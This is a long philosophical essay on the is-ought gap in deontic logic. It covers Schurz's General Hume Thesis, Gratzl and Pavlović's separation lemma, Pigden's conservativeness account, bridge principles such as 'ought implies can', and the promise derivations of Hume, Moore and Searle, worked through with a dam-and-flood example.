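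The replacement affects only what stands under an O, so replacing p with ¬p turns "p or Op" into "p or O¬p". It must also be uniform. Replacing both q's in Oq → Oq with r gives Or → Or, and both formulas follow from every premise. Replacing only the second q gives Oq → Or, which does not follow from every premise.

Unlike Restall and Russell's law, the General Thesis covers both general norms, such as "every citizen ought to vote", and bridge principles. The fact that the river is not rising entails "if the river is rising, the operators ought to open the dam", but it also entails "if the river is rising, the operators ought to keep the dam shut". So a fact can entail a bridge principle, but only if it also entails one that prescribes the opposite.

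The General Thesis also yields an argument against deriving a plain obligation from a forecast in standard deontic logic. If a forecast entailed Oq, then by the General Thesis it would also entail O¬q. These cannot both be true in standard deontic logic, so the forecast would have to be inconsistent.

In richer logics, one of the two theses can hold while the other fails, even without a bridge axiom. One can construct an example from an unusual logic of possibility that Schurz (1995) mentions in passing in an erratum to his paper *How Far Can Hume's Is-Ought Thesis be Generalized* (1991). In this logic, every world meets at least one of two conditions: it is possible from every world that is possible from it, or every world possible from those worlds is also possible from it. The matching axiom scheme is (A → □◇A) ∨ (□B → □□B), where ∨ means "or". It contains no O, so it is not a bridge axiom.

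Let A be p and let B be Oq. If p is true and □◇p is false, the left half of the axiom is false, so the right half, □Oq → □□Oq, must be true. The premises, p and ¬□◇p, are consistent and purely descriptive. The conclusion is not a logical truth, and its only letter, q, occurs only within the scope of O, so the Special Thesis fails. The General Thesis still holds, because the conclusion would follow with any other sentence in place of q. The conclusion would also be useless to the operators, who could not learn from it whether q is obligatory. The General Thesis therefore seems the better statement of what Hume's law is supposed to exclude.

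### The theorem and why it holds

Schurz's main theorem is that the General Hume Thesis holds in an alethic-deontic logic if and only if that logic can be axiomatised without bridge axioms. The theorem covers any extension of a minimal system in which □ and O each obey a distribution principle and whatever is provable is both necessary and obligatory, including extensions with "all" and "some".

The proof is easiest to follow when the premise is a plain factual sentence D and the conclusion is Oq. Since D is consistent, it is true at some world w. Since Oq is not a logical truth, it is false at some world v, possibly in a different model. One then constructs a new world that has the same facts as w but the same acceptable worlds as v. D is true at the new world because it depends only on the facts there, while Oq is false because it depends only on the acceptable worlds. So D does not entail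 Oq.

In the dam example, w could be a world where the engineer's forecast is correct, and v one where the farmer's norms are in force and the gates may stay shut. In the new world, the river behaves as the engineer forecast and the farmer's norms are in force.

This works only if the new world satisfies the axioms of the logic. Standard deontic logic requires that each world have at least one acceptable world, and the new world gets one from v. But if the logic also had the bridge axiom OA → A, on which whatever ought to happen does happen, each world would have to be acceptable from its own standpoint. The new world might not be, because its facts and its norms come from different worlds.

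Sentences with □ make the proof harder. The truth of □Oq at a world depends on the norms at every world possible from it, so changing the norms at one world is not enough. Schurz solves this by doubling the whole model. Suppose that D entails a mixed conclusion A, and let A* be A with q replaced by r wherever q stands under an O. The aim is to show that D also entails A*.

- Suppose that it does not. Then there is a model with a world where D is true and A* is false.
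- Make a copy of every world in the model. Let possibility lead only from originals to originals and from copies to copies, and let acceptability lead only to copies. If one world was acceptable from another, its copy is now acceptable both from that other world and from that world's copy. Every sentence keeps its truth value, because each copy is exactly like its original.
- Now change the facts in the copies alone, so that q is true in exactly those copies where r is true.
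- At the original world, D is still true, because a sentence without O depends only on the originals. But A is now false there, because what stands under O depends only on the copies, where q now behaves as r does.
- So D does not entail A, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Doubling the model separates the facts that descriptive sentences depend on from the facts that obligations depend on. A bridge axiom can rule out this construction. For instance, if whatever is necessary is obligatory, then every acceptable world has to be possible, but in the doubled model no copy is possible from any original. The General Thesis is also false in that logic, since □p entails Op but not Oq.

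The 1995 erratum makes two corrections. The proof has to start from one of the original worlds, which the 1991 paper had failed to ensure. Schurz had also claimed that a logic's models only need to fall into two separate parts in this way. He withdrew this claim and required the second part to be a double of the first.

Identity is an exception to the theorem. Many logics treat "is the same thing as" as a logical symbol and assume that if a and b are the same thing, they are the same in every world. They are then the same in every acceptable world, so "a is b" entails "it ought to be that a is b". This inference crosses the gap, and no word under the "ought" can be replaced. It hardly threatens Hume, though, because its conclusion only requires something that is already the case.

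### A proof without possible worlds

Schurz's argument relies on models, whereas Gratzl and Pavlović (2023), in *Is, Ought, and Cut*, prove the Special Thesis by examining the structure of derivations. They use a sequent calculus, a system of rules for deriving expressions of the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are collections of sentences. Γ ⇒ Δ means that if every sentence in Γ is true, at least one sentence in Δ is true. If Γ is empty, at least one sentence in Δ must be true in every case, so if Δ contains only one sentence, it is a logical truth. If Δ is empty, the sentences in Γ are inconsistent.

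A derivation that went from facts through a mixed sentence to a norm would use a rule called cut. If one can derive C from some premises, and a conclusion from C, then cut allows one to derive the conclusion from the original premises, and C disappears. In the systems that Gratzl and Pavlović use, anything that one can derive with cut one can also derive without it. In a derivation without cut, every sentence is a part of some sentence in the final line. So if the final line has only purely descriptive and purely normative sentences, a mixed sentence can appear in the derivation only as the content of an "ought".

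The central step is the separation lemma. Suppose one can derive Γ₁, Γ₂ ⇒ Δ₁, Δ₂, where the sentences in Γ₁ and Δ₁ are purely descriptive and those in Γ₂ and Δ₂ are purely normative. Then one can derive either Γ₁ ⇒ Δ₁ or Γ₂ ⇒ Δ₂, so either the descriptive sentences or the normative ones are enough by themselves.

The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation. The shortest derivations consist of a single line with the same elementary sentence on both sides of the arrow. Elementary sentences are descriptive, so the descriptive half is enough. A longer derivation may end with a rule for "and", "or", "not" or "if". Such a rule breaks a sentence into parts of the same kind as the whole, so by the induction hypothesis each earlier line has a derivable half. Suppose the rule works on a normative sentence. If one of the earlier lines has a derivable descriptive half, that half is what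 the lemma requires. Otherwise the normative halves are all derivable, and the rule combines them into the normative half of the final line. The same reasoning, with the halves exchanged, covers a descriptive sentence. The derivation may also end with a rule for O. These rules work only on sentences that begin with O and carry any other sentences in the line along unchanged, so one can leave those out and keep the normative half.

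The Special Thesis follows from the lemma. If one could derive a purely normative conclusion from purely descriptive premises, then one could derive either the premises with nothing on the right, so that they are inconsistent, or the conclusion with nothing on the left, so that it is a logical truth. By the same reasoning, a purely descriptive conclusion follows from purely normative premises only if the premises are inconsistent or the conclusion is a logical truth.

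Gratzl and Pavlović prove the lemma for four logics: standard deontic logic (SDL), a version of it without the rule that logical truths are obligatory (RD), a minimal system due to Brian Chellas (CMD), and a still weaker one (ED).

| Principle | SDL | RD | CMD | ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical truths are obligatory | yes | no | no | no |
| Obligations never conflict | yes | yes | no | no |
| Whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory | yes | yes | yes | no |
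| No contradiction is obligatory | yes | yes | yes | yes |

There are reasons to prefer the weaker systems. In SDL there is always at least one obligation, yet presumably there were none before there were any rational agents. SDL also rules out conflicting obligations, but people who make promises carelessly can end up with them. James Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer is a reason to adopt ED, the weakest system. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. He does kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Since killing her gently entails killing her, it follows in the three stronger systems that he ought to kill her. The separation lemma holds for any combination of the rules for O that Gratzl and Pavlović consider, so it holds however one resolves these puzzles. The Special Thesis is therefore much less controversial than most of deontic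 logic.

They also add an operator for belief. "Anna believes that the operators ought to open the dam" describes Anna's state of mind, so they suggest counting it as descriptive whatever she believes. No norm follows from such sentences, even if Anna is a perfect logician. Knowledge is different, because what a person knows is true. "Anna knows that the operators ought to open the dam" entails that they ought to open it, so if reports of knowledge are descriptive, the principle that whatever is known is true acts as a bridge. Gratzl and Pavlović restore the gap by limiting the principle to known sentences that contain no "ought". This seems right, since nobody could establish that Anna knows what the operators ought to do without first establishing what they ought to do.

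Their method does not yet cover as much as Schurz's. They leave the General Thesis for later work, which they expect will require a version of the lemma for a logic with quantifiers. They also leave open whether the lemma extends to stronger deontic logics and what happens when one adds other bridge principles, of which there could be any number.

### Pigden's rival explanation

Pigden accepts Schurz's proofs but thinks Hume's law has a much simpler basis. He defines an expression as vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He then proves that a non-logical expression that is absent from the premises can occur only vacuously in the conclusion. The proof relies only on the fact that replacing a non-logical expression throughout a valid argument produces another valid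 argument. If the expression isn't in the premises, the replacement changes only the conclusion, so the new conclusion follows from the same premises.

For example, "the river is rising" entails "either the river is rising or it ought to be that the gates open". If "it ought to be that" is a non-logical phrase, one can replace it with "Anna hopes that" and the argument is still valid. Any other non-logical word, such as "hedgehog", can be replaced in the same way. Pigden concludes that Hume's law is a trivial instance of what he calls the conservativeness of logic, the principle that one cannot get out of a valid argument what one has not put in.

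Pigden replaces the "ought", while Schurz keeps it and replaces the expressions in its scope. Schurz has to do this because he treats O as a logical symbol whose meaning the axioms partly fix. In standard deontic logic, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p) follows from any premises (∧ is "and"). Its O is not vacuous, because replacing O with ◇ gives the claim that p and ¬p are never both possible, which is false of most sentences. So by Pigden's criterion, deontic logic allows a non-vacuous "ought" to follow from an "is". Pigden agrees that if "ought" is a logical symbol, his version of Hume's law is false and Schurz's is the one to use.

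Schurz at first believed that Pigden also had to treat "ought" as a predicate, such as "is obligatory", instead of an operator that applies to whole sentences. Pigden reports that they cleared this up in conversation. Steven Kuhn had developed a logic in which operators like O are non-logical, and Pigden's theorem holds there too. In Kuhn's system, people have to state the former axioms of deontic logic openly as premises, which removes Pigden's worry about moral assumptions hidden in the logic.

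Their disagreement therefore comes down to whether "ought" has a logic of its own. Pigden argues that it does not, because the principles of deontic logic are not true by virtue of meaning. To show this, he needs only a conceivable counterexample to each. Orestes had a duty to kill Clytemnestra, who had murdered his father, and a duty not to kill her, because she was his mother. If this is conceivable, it cannot be a logical truth that obligations never conflict. Some weaker logics allow conflicts but imply that once two obligations conflict, everything is obligatory. Pigden replies that Orestes had no duty to tap-dance through Mycenae singing sea shanties. He also rejects the principle that two obligations add up to an obligation to do both. He says he ought to be a better father, a better philosopher, a better athlete and several other things, but he has no obligation to be all of them,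 since nobody could manage it.

Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, objects that Pigden's notion of validity is too narrow. People who say that no "ought" follows from an "is" mean "follows" in the ordinary sense, which she thinks is unlikely to exclude the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", or from "true" to "possible". Pigden would answer that Orestes was not permitted to do what he was obliged to do. Both have a point, but Pigden's counterexamples do not show that there is no deontic logic, because none of those just described affects ED, the weakest of the four systems that Gratzl and Pavlović consider. ED allows obligations to conflict without implying that everything is then obligatory, and it does not turn two separate obligations into an obligation to do both things. Pigden could look for a conceivable morality in which people have a duty to do something contradictory, but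 that is much harder to imagine than Orestes' predicament.

The is-ought gap does not depend on whether Pigden or Schurz is right. Pigden's theorem applies if "ought" is an ordinary word, and Schurz's applies if it is a logical operator without bridge axioms. In a later essay on Hume, Pigden credits both himself and Schurz with showing that nobody can derive a substantive "ought" from an "is" by logic alone.

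### What follows for naturalism and non-cognitivism

The dispute matters more for what the gap implies about the nature of morality. Naturalists, in Pigden's sense, hold that some moral judgements are true and that no special moral facts are needed to make them true. Neither theorem refutes them, because a moral property could be identical to a natural one even if nobody could derive the identity by logic, including a logic with axioms for "ought". Logic alone doesn't establish that water is H₂O either.

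The issue matters more to non-cognitivists, who use the gap to argue that moral judgements express feelings or prescribe actions. Pigden replies to them with a comparison to hedgehogs, but he admits that he cannot use this reply if "ought" is a logical operator. In that case logic is not conservative with respect to "ought", and something else has to explain why facts never entail a relevant obligation.

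Pigden constructs the best explanation he can on behalf of his opponents. In deontic logic, whether p is obligatory at a world depends on the worlds that are ideal from its standpoint, not on what that world is like, so a description of the facts cannot settle it. One can then ask why obligation should work in this way, and a non-cognitivist could answer that the purpose of moral judgements is to prescribe how the world should be and not to describe how it is. Pigden, who believes that moral judgements try to state facts and fail, dislikes this argument and regards it as a reason to hope that Schurz is wrong. (Schurz does not call himself a non-cognitivist, because he associates the label with the view that norms have no logic. But he does treat normative statements as prescriptions, and he thinks that many different moral attitudes are equally possible.)

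Pigden concedes too much here. In the usual logic of belief, whether Anna believes that p depends in the same way on other worlds, namely those compatible with everything she believes. No description of the river entails that she believes it is rising, and Gratzl and Pavlović prove a separation lemma for belief that parallels the one for obligation. Yet "Anna believes that the river is rising" states a fact about Anna, and nobody takes the gap between rivers and beliefs to show that reports of belief are prescriptions. If "ought" is the same general kind of operator, the structure that explains the is-ought gap is compatible with moral judgements being descriptions too. Non-cognitivists would need a feature of "ought" that "Anna believes that" lacks, and Schurz's theorem does not provide one.

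## What changes when bridge principles are added to the logic

Schurz's main theorem covers logics without bridge axioms, but many philosophers accept at least one, "ought implies can". With this axiom, or the related "must implies ought", one can derive norms from facts. But the derived norms never require anything that the facts leave open, so the engineer at the dam needs a different sort of bridge principle.

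### Ought implies can

If the gates have rusted shut and nobody can open them, it seems to follow that the operators have no duty to open them. This inference relies on the axiom OA → ◇A, which says that whatever is obligatory is possible. By contraposition, ¬◇A → ¬OA, so whatever is impossible is not obligatory. As Russell recounts, George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this step appears to lead from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion. Anyone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" therefore seems forced to give up Hume's law.

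Whether the inference from "cannot" to "not obligated" is valid depends on what kind of truth "ought implies can" is. Notter (2021), in *« Devoir-implique-pouvoir » et le problème des négations de normes*, lists several views. Some philosophers take the principle to be part of the meaning of "ought". Others think it is a moral truth, which would make it a normative premise, so the argument would no longer start from facts alone. Still others believe that people who say "ought" merely presuppose "can". On that view, "the operators ought to open the gates" is out of place when the gates are stuck, but it may not be false, so one cannot infer its negation.

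Suppose the operators sold the winch that opens the gates and spent the money. According to the axiom, they no longer have a duty to open the gates. A defender can reasonably say that they violated an earlier duty to keep the winch. But people who insist that the operators still ought to open the gates do not seem to misunderstand the word "ought", which supports Schurz's doubt that the principle is true by virtue of meaning.

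### Whether the absence of a duty is a norm

The contraposed principle yields only denials of duties. Mark Nelson argued in 1995 that such a denial is not a normative claim, because it is compatible with moral nihilism, the view that all moral claims are false. A nihilist, who thinks nobody has any duties, can agree that the operators have no duty to open the gates.

Notter disagrees. She notes that ¬OA is equivalent to P¬A, so "the operators have no duty to open the gates" amounts to "the operators are permitted to leave the gates shut", which sounds like a norm. One might object that a permission doesn't require anyone to do anything, and she answers that it forbids other people to do certain things. For example, if someone is permitted to sell an organ, others are forbidden to prevent the sale. But this does not hold for permissions in general. Each of two runners in a race is permitted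 to win, and each is also permitted to run faster to stop the other from winning.

Her argument from questions is better. Answering "yes" when asked whether the operators have a duty is making a normative claim, and it would be strange if answering "no" were not.

Notter responds to nihilism by distinguishing two formulas. The nihilist holds ¬∃x Ox, "there is no action that is obligatory", while a person who denies a particular duty holds ∃x ¬Ox, "there is an action that is not obligatory". Notter takes the second formula to imply a permission and so to be incompatible with nihilism. But in ordinary logic, the first formula implies the second as long as any actions exist. To keep them apart, "not obligatory" has to mean that an action has the moral status of being optional. Contraposing "ought implies can" shows only that an action someone cannot perform is not obligatory, which the nihilist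 already believes.

Nelson therefore seems to be right that the conclusion does not commit anyone to the existence of moral facts, but it can still matter to people who believe in duties. Operators who thought they had a duty to open the gates can stop counting it among their duties. The conclusion gives them no new duties, and the only thing it permits is leaving shut the gates they cannot open.

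### Must implies ought

Russell thinks that reclassifying denials of duties would not save Hume's law, because "ought implies can" belongs to a family of eight principles that she expects to stand or fall together:

| Ought implies can | Must implies ought |
|---|---|
| OA → ◇A | □A → OA |
| ¬◇A → ¬OA | ¬OA → ¬□A |
| □A → PA | PA → ◇A |
| ¬PA → ¬□A | ¬◇A → ¬PA |

The principles in each column are equivalent to one another, by contraposition or by replacing A with ¬A. Those in the right-hand column are stronger, since in standard deontic logic whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In terms of possible worlds, "ought implies can" requires at least one acceptable world to be possible, while "must implies ought" requires every acceptable world to be possible.

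Russell observes that □A → PA and □A → OA lead from facts to norms without any negation. In □A → PA, the notation merely hides the negation, because P is short for ¬O¬. But the conclusion of □A → OA is an obligation, which nobody can dismiss as the mere absence of a duty.

However, one can accept that it is unfair to demand the impossible without accepting that the impossible is forbidden, so accepting the principles in the left-hand column may not require accepting those in the right-hand column. Russell suggests that the reasoning behind "ought implies can" also supports PA → ◇A, "whatever is permitted is possible". But Georg Henrik von Wright, whom Notter quotes, noted that if permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, then people are permitted to do whatever they cannot do. Nobody has prohibited jumping over the moon, so on this view it is permitted, but on the principles in the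 right-hand column it is forbidden.

Vranas uses "must implies ought" as a counterexample to the version of Hume's law that Restall and Russell published in 2010. In their models, as he presents them, the morally satisfactory worlds are a subset of the possible ones, so whatever holds in every possible world holds in every satisfactory one. "A is necessary" therefore entails "A is obligatory". Under Restall and Russell's definitions, the premise is descriptive, since no change of norms makes it false, and the conclusion is normative. Vranas's argument depends only on how the models define "obligatory", though it may sound absurd to call 2 + 2 = 4 obligatory.

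Restall and Russell could reply that some satisfactory worlds are not possible. Vranas finds this implausible, and he is right if "possible" means logically possible. But the river model rules out much more than logic does. A world in which the river never rose might be morally better than any world that the model allows. If "possible" means allowed by the model, "must implies ought" also implies, implausibly, that if the town is going to flood whatever anyone does, then it ought to flood. The axiom is more plausible if "acceptable" means acceptable among the outcomes that are still possible.

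### Why only trivial norms follow

Schurz studied logics with each of these two axioms. He found that they allow only trivial inferences from "is" to "ought", so a weakened version of Hume's thesis still holds. Roughly, an inference from the facts to Op is trivial if the facts also imply p, which means that the duty is fulfilled.

A simple construction shows why, at least in standard deontic logic plus the assumption that whatever is necessary is true. Suppose D entails Op, where D and p are both descriptive.

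- Take any model in which D is true at some world w.
- Change the norms so that the only acceptable world from each world is that world itself. D is still true at w, because it does not depend on the norms.
- Every world is possible from itself, so every acceptable world is possible, and both bridge axioms hold in the new model.
- Since D entails Op, Op is true at w. This means that p is true at every world acceptable from w, and the only one is w itself.

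So D entails p. One can also choose any other world that is possible from w as w's only acceptable world. By the same reasoning, p must be true there too, so D entails that p is necessary. The argument also works for permissions, because if there is only one acceptable world, whatever is permitted is also obligatory.

The engineer's forecast entails that the town will flood unless the gates open, but it does not entail that the gates will open. So even with both axioms, it does not entail that the gates ought to open. A forecast could entail this only if it also entailed that the gates were certain to open, in which case the advice would be of no use to the operators.

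Obligations about obligations make triviality harder to define. In a note, Schurz asks whether OOp should count as trivial when the premises imply p but not Op.

Russell allows for these inferences by building an exception into Hume's law. In her models, a set of "superb" worlds determines what is obligatory. A sentence is normative if changing which worlds are superb can turn it from true to false. She proves that non-normative premises entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are superb. The stuck gates are an example of this exception. If the gates do not open in any possible world, they do not open in any superb world, so no choice of superb worlds makes it obligatory to open them. Russell compares this with the inference from "p is necessary" to "p will happen". Facts about the present usually leave the future open,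 but the necessity of p rules out every future in which p never happens.

This explains well why the inferences are valid, but the theorem prohibits less than it appears to. Non-normative premises stay true however one changes the superb worlds, so any conclusion they entail stays true as well. Every valid argument from such premises therefore falls under the exception, and the theorem, unlike Schurz's results, cannot rule out any particular inference from facts to norms.

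### From obligatory ends to necessary means

"Must implies ought" is more useful when one of the premises is already a norm. Suppose that the town ought to stay dry (OA). Suppose also that the town can stay dry only if the gates open, so that □(A → B), where B is "the gates open". One can then reason as follows:

1. O(A → B), from □(A → B) by "must implies ought".
2. OA → OB, from line 1 by the distribution axiom of standard deontic logic.
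3. OB, from line 2 and OA.

So the gates ought to open. Without "must implies ought", the argument fails, because there might be an acceptable but impossible world in which the town is dry and the gates are shut, such as one where the river never rose.

"Ought implies can" supports only the weaker conclusion that it is permissible for the gates to open. If they ought to stay shut, then the town ought to stay dry with the gates shut. By "ought implies can", this would have to be possible, but according to the forecast it is not.

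This derivation shows how a forecast can contribute to a conclusion about what ought to be done, but it does not cross the is-ought gap, because OA was already a premise. The farmer downstream can reject OA. An engineer who merely wants the town to stay dry also lacks this premise, because wanting an outcome does not make it obligatory.

The derivation also fails to distinguish means from side effects. If the town can stay dry only if the farmer's fields are under water, the same three steps show that they ought to be under water. The farmer can run the argument in reverse: it is not the case that the fields ought to be under water, so it is not the case that the town ought to stay dry. Both arguments are valid. The axiom shows that the engineer and the farmer cannot both be right, but not which of them is wrong.

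One could block the conclusion about the fields by giving up distribution, as in ED, the weakest of the four deontic logics that Gratzl and Pavlović consider. But the argument for opening the gates also depends on distribution.

### Knowing what is obligatory

If □ stands for knowledge instead of necessity, □Op → Op lets us infer from "Anna knows that the operators ought to open the dam" that they ought to open it. Unlike the norms that follow from the other two axioms, this one could guide action, because the premise doesn't imply that anybody will open the dam.

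The inference does not conflict with Schurz's main theorem. Schurz does not count □Op as purely descriptive, because it contains an O. The inference crosses the is-ought gap only if one classifies every report of knowledge as descriptive, even a report that someone knows p is obligatory.

Gratzl and Pavlović prove that their restriction to known sentences without an "ought" does not affect any derivation whose final line has no "ought" inside a "knows". But under the restriction, Anna's knowledge of a duty no longer implies that the duty exists, so "knows" behaves much like "believes" when applied to norms. An alternative is to keep the usual meaning of "knows" and count reports of moral knowledge as partly normative. This seems better because it restores the gap while still letting knowledge of a duty imply that the duty exists. It also explains why the engineer cannot use "the inspector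 knows that the gates ought to open" against the farmer as a neutral fact about the inspector.

### Defining obligation as a kind of necessity

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger each proposed defining obligation in terms of necessity. In Kanger's form, OA means □(d → A), where d is the statement that the world meets all the demands of morality. A is obligatory if the world could not meet those demands without it. The only further assumption is ◇d, that it is possible to meet them.

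Both bridge axioms then follow from the logic of necessity. If A is necessary, it holds in every possible world, including every world where d holds, so A is obligatory. If A is obligatory, it holds wherever d does, and since d holds in at least one possible world, A is possible. The ban on conflicting obligations also follows, because A and ¬A cannot both hold in a world where d is true.

Whether this definition turns every "ought" into an "is" depends on d. Anderson used a sentence about a sanction, so that something is obligatory if its absence necessarily brings the sanction about. Suppose d is the sentence "Nobody fines the operators." This is descriptive, and a lawyer could find out whether the operators can avoid a fine only by opening the gates. But people sometimes escape fines after doing wrong and incur them for doing right, so this definition does not capture what "ought" means.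 If d is instead "The operators do everything they ought to do," the definition has the right meaning, but nobody can tell which worlds satisfy d without already knowing what the operators ought to do. The engineer and the farmer can agree about which worlds are possible and still disagree about which satisfy d.

Morscher (2016), in *The Descriptive-Normative Dichotomy and the So Called Naturalistic Fallacy*, distinguishes reporting where the boundary between descriptive and normative discourse lies in a given language from stipulating where it should lie. Even if a logician stipulated that d is descriptive, the operators would still have to decide whether to do what d requires.

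Russell tests whether a sentence's truth depends on which worlds are superb, so she does not need a list of normative words, which she considers an advantage. By this test, a sentence about fines is descriptive, and "this world is superb" is normative. But before applying the test to d, one has to decide whether d is about fines or about superb worlds, which was the original question.

### Formal and substantive bridge principles

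The most direct bridge axiom is A → OA, "whatever is the case ought to be the case". Heck (2011) takes the question of whether "is" implies "ought", in its most obvious form, to be whether to accept this axiom, and doubts that the formal study of deontic logic will answer it. Logic can still show what the axiom would imply, for example that if the operators sabotage the gates, they ought to sabotage them. The axiom would also validate the argument "Abortion takes place. Hence, abortion is obligatory", which Gratzl and Pavlović use to illustrate what Hume's law excludes.

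In standard deontic logic, the axiom implies its converse. If A is obligatory but false, then ¬A is true, so by the axiom ¬A is obligatory too, which contradicts the ban on conflicting obligations. "Ought" and "is" would therefore be equivalent, and nobody could do wrong. Whatever the operators decided, they would be doing what they ought to do, so the axiom could not help them decide.

In models of this logic, the only world acceptable from any given world is that world itself, as in the construction that showed why only trivial norms follow from the facts. "Ought implies can" and "must implies ought" are both compatible with this, so no description of the facts, combined with those two axioms, can show that someone has failed to do a duty.

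These axioms are formal, meaning they contain only logical symbols and letters that can stand for any sentence. "Ought implies can" and "must implies ought" constrain which norms a person can consistently accept. For example, someone who accepts an end must also accept the necessary means to it, but the axioms do not supply the end.

A formal axiom that yielded the engineer's conclusion would also yield many absurd ones. Suppose an axiom allowed the engineer to infer OB from "necessarily, C unless B", and so to conclude from the forecast that the gates ought to open. A formal axiom cannot be restricted to floods, because "flood" is not a logical word, so C and B could be any sentences. If only a fire could prevent tomorrow's lessons at the town's school, the same axiom would imply that the school ought to burn down.

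A substantive bridge principle does contain such words, as in "people ought to keep their promises". Searle considers this principle true by virtue of meaning, as does Jean-Louis Gardies, according to Notter. By this principle, a man who has promised to pay five dollars ought to pay, whether or not he ever does. The engineer's premise about towns and floods is also substantive, and it can imply that the operators ought to open gates that would otherwise stay shut.

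## Where a substantive bridge principle could come from

If the engineer tells the farmer that people ought to prevent floods, the farmer can ask why. The engineer might answer that the principle is analytic, so anyone who denies it has misunderstood the word "ought". If the principle is instead synthetic, its truth depends on more than the meanings of its words, and the engineer has to support it in some other way. Schurz looked for analytic bridge principles and concluded that there are none, or at least none beyond practically trivial ones like "ought implies can". If he is right, any principle that could help the operators is synthetic. But some philosophers have tried to base substantive bridge principles on the meanings of moral words, and Hume may have been one of them.

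### Defining virtue and goodness

Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), defines virtue as whatever action or quality of mind gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval, and vice as the opposite. He then treats the question of which actions have this effect as "a plain matter of fact". On his account, people use reason to work out what an action will lead to, and a feeling for the happiness of mankind makes them prefer the useful result to the harmful one. The spectator must know all the circumstances before judging, such as which man was the aggressor in a killing. At the dam, the spectator would therefore need the forecast before giving approval.

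Unlike Qu, Pigden takes this definition to give the meaning of the word "virtue", and he finds in the *Treatise* an argument that uses it to derive a duty from facts:

- A trait is a virtue if a suitably qualified spectator approves of it.
- People have an obligation to do whatever they would displease such a spectator, in a certain way, by neglecting.
- Qualified spectators approve when people keep promises and disapprove when they break them.
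- Therefore keeping promises is a virtue, and people have an obligation to do it.

The first two lines are the bridge principles, and Hume needs both to be true by definition. A spectator is qualified if he takes a general point of view, instead of thinking only of his own interests, and is not misled by factual mistakes or false religion.

With these definitions, one could settle the dispute at the dam by finding out how qualified spectators react to operators who leave the gates shut, as long as the spectators agreed. But two impartial and well-informed people might weigh a flooded town against a farmer's consent differently, and the definitions do not cover that case.

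Pigden rejects the definitions because an informed spectator who takes the general point of view could conceivably approve of something that is not a virtue. One can always ask whether the spectator is right to approve. If Hume's definition gave the meaning of "virtue", this question would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried.

G. E. Moore built a general argument from questions like this in *Principia Ethica* (1903). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) distinguishes two versions. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant". In the first version, "pleasure is good" then amounts to "pleasure is pleasure", yet people who assert it think they are making a claim that others could dispute. In the second, "this is pleasant but not good" would contradict itself, but it does not seem to. Whether pleasant things are good is an open question, and Moore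 held that it stays open whatever natural property one puts in place of pleasure.

Bertrand Russell soon applied the argument to one of Moore's own definitions. Moore had defined "one ought to do x" as "x will produce the most good possible". Russell objected that people who say we ought to do what will produce the most good do not just mean that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore gave up the definition but kept the principle, and later called it self-evident that the right action is always the one that most promotes the good. He had turned an analytic bridge principle into a synthetic one without changing which actions count as right.

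William Frankena complained in 1939 that the open-question argument begs the question, since anyone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. Moore could reply that "pleasure is good" is not obvious in the way that "a bachelor is an unmarried man" is, but a true definition need not be obvious. If every correct analysis of a concept seemed trivial to people who already have it, no analysis could teach anyone anything, and Moore did not accept that conclusion. People can evidently use a word well without being able to spell out what it means.

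*Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Frank Jackson compares moral definitions with long sums. We can sensibly doubt the result of a long addition, he points out, because whoever did it may have made a mistake. In the same way, we could sensibly doubt that rightness is maximising expected pleasure, even if this is what "rightness" means.

Ross, a defender of Moore's view, answered this kind of objection by arguing that when people accept a correct analysis, they normally come to see that it only spells out what they meant all along, and that this doesn't happen with "good". Someone who becomes convinced that only pleasure is good still regards that as a discovery about pleasure, which other people could dispute without misusing a word. Jackson's comparison also has a weak point, because people who doubt a sum can add it up again, and careful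 people get the same total, but nobody has a comparable check for a definition of "right". Moore did not refute every possible definition, but the engineer still needs one particular definition and a way to show the farmer that it is correct.

A principle could also be knowable by reflection without being true by definition. *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori* (2021) defends this view of moral principles and argues that the open-question argument cannot establish Hume's law. Moore held a similar view of the principle about promoting the good, though he denied that moral intuition is infallible. The engineer and the farmer could therefore both reflect carefully and find different principles evident.

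### Promises, duels and the rules of an institution

Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from an institution instead of a moral word. His derivation has five steps, and he states what must be added to get from each step to the next.

| Step | What Searle adds to reach it |
|---|---|
| 1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Nothing. This is the starting point. |
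| 2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars. | Under certain conditions, anyone who utters these words makes this promise, and the conditions hold. |
| 3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise something is, by definition, to place oneself under an obligation to do it. |
| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | People who place themselves under an obligation have that obligation, other things being equal, and other things are equal. |
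| 5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. | People ought to do what they have an obligation to do, other things being equal, and other things are equal. |

The conditions in the second step are that Smith is present, that both men are conscious and speak English, and that Jones is serious and is not acting, joking, drugged or hypnotised. Searle regards these as plain facts, and the remaining additions as tautologies or further facts about the case. He also insists that the conclusion does not depend on what Jones wants.

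The phrase "other things being equal" seems to conceal a moral judgement. *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'* (James and Judith Thomson, 1964) attacks the last two steps of Searle's derivation, which depend on that phrase. In Pigden's version of the objection, one cannot know that Jones ought to pay without knowing that nothing outweighs the promise, such as a duty to spend the money on a destitute relative. Searle had already replied in his article that nobody has to rule out every conceivable reason against paying. If no one in fact has such a reason to give, the condition holds and there is nothing to evaluate. He would also accept the conclusion that Jones ought to pay if other things are equal, and Pigden agrees that this would be enough. "You ought to obey the sovereign's commands" is also conditional, since it applies only if the sovereign commands something, but it is certainly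 a substantive moral claim.

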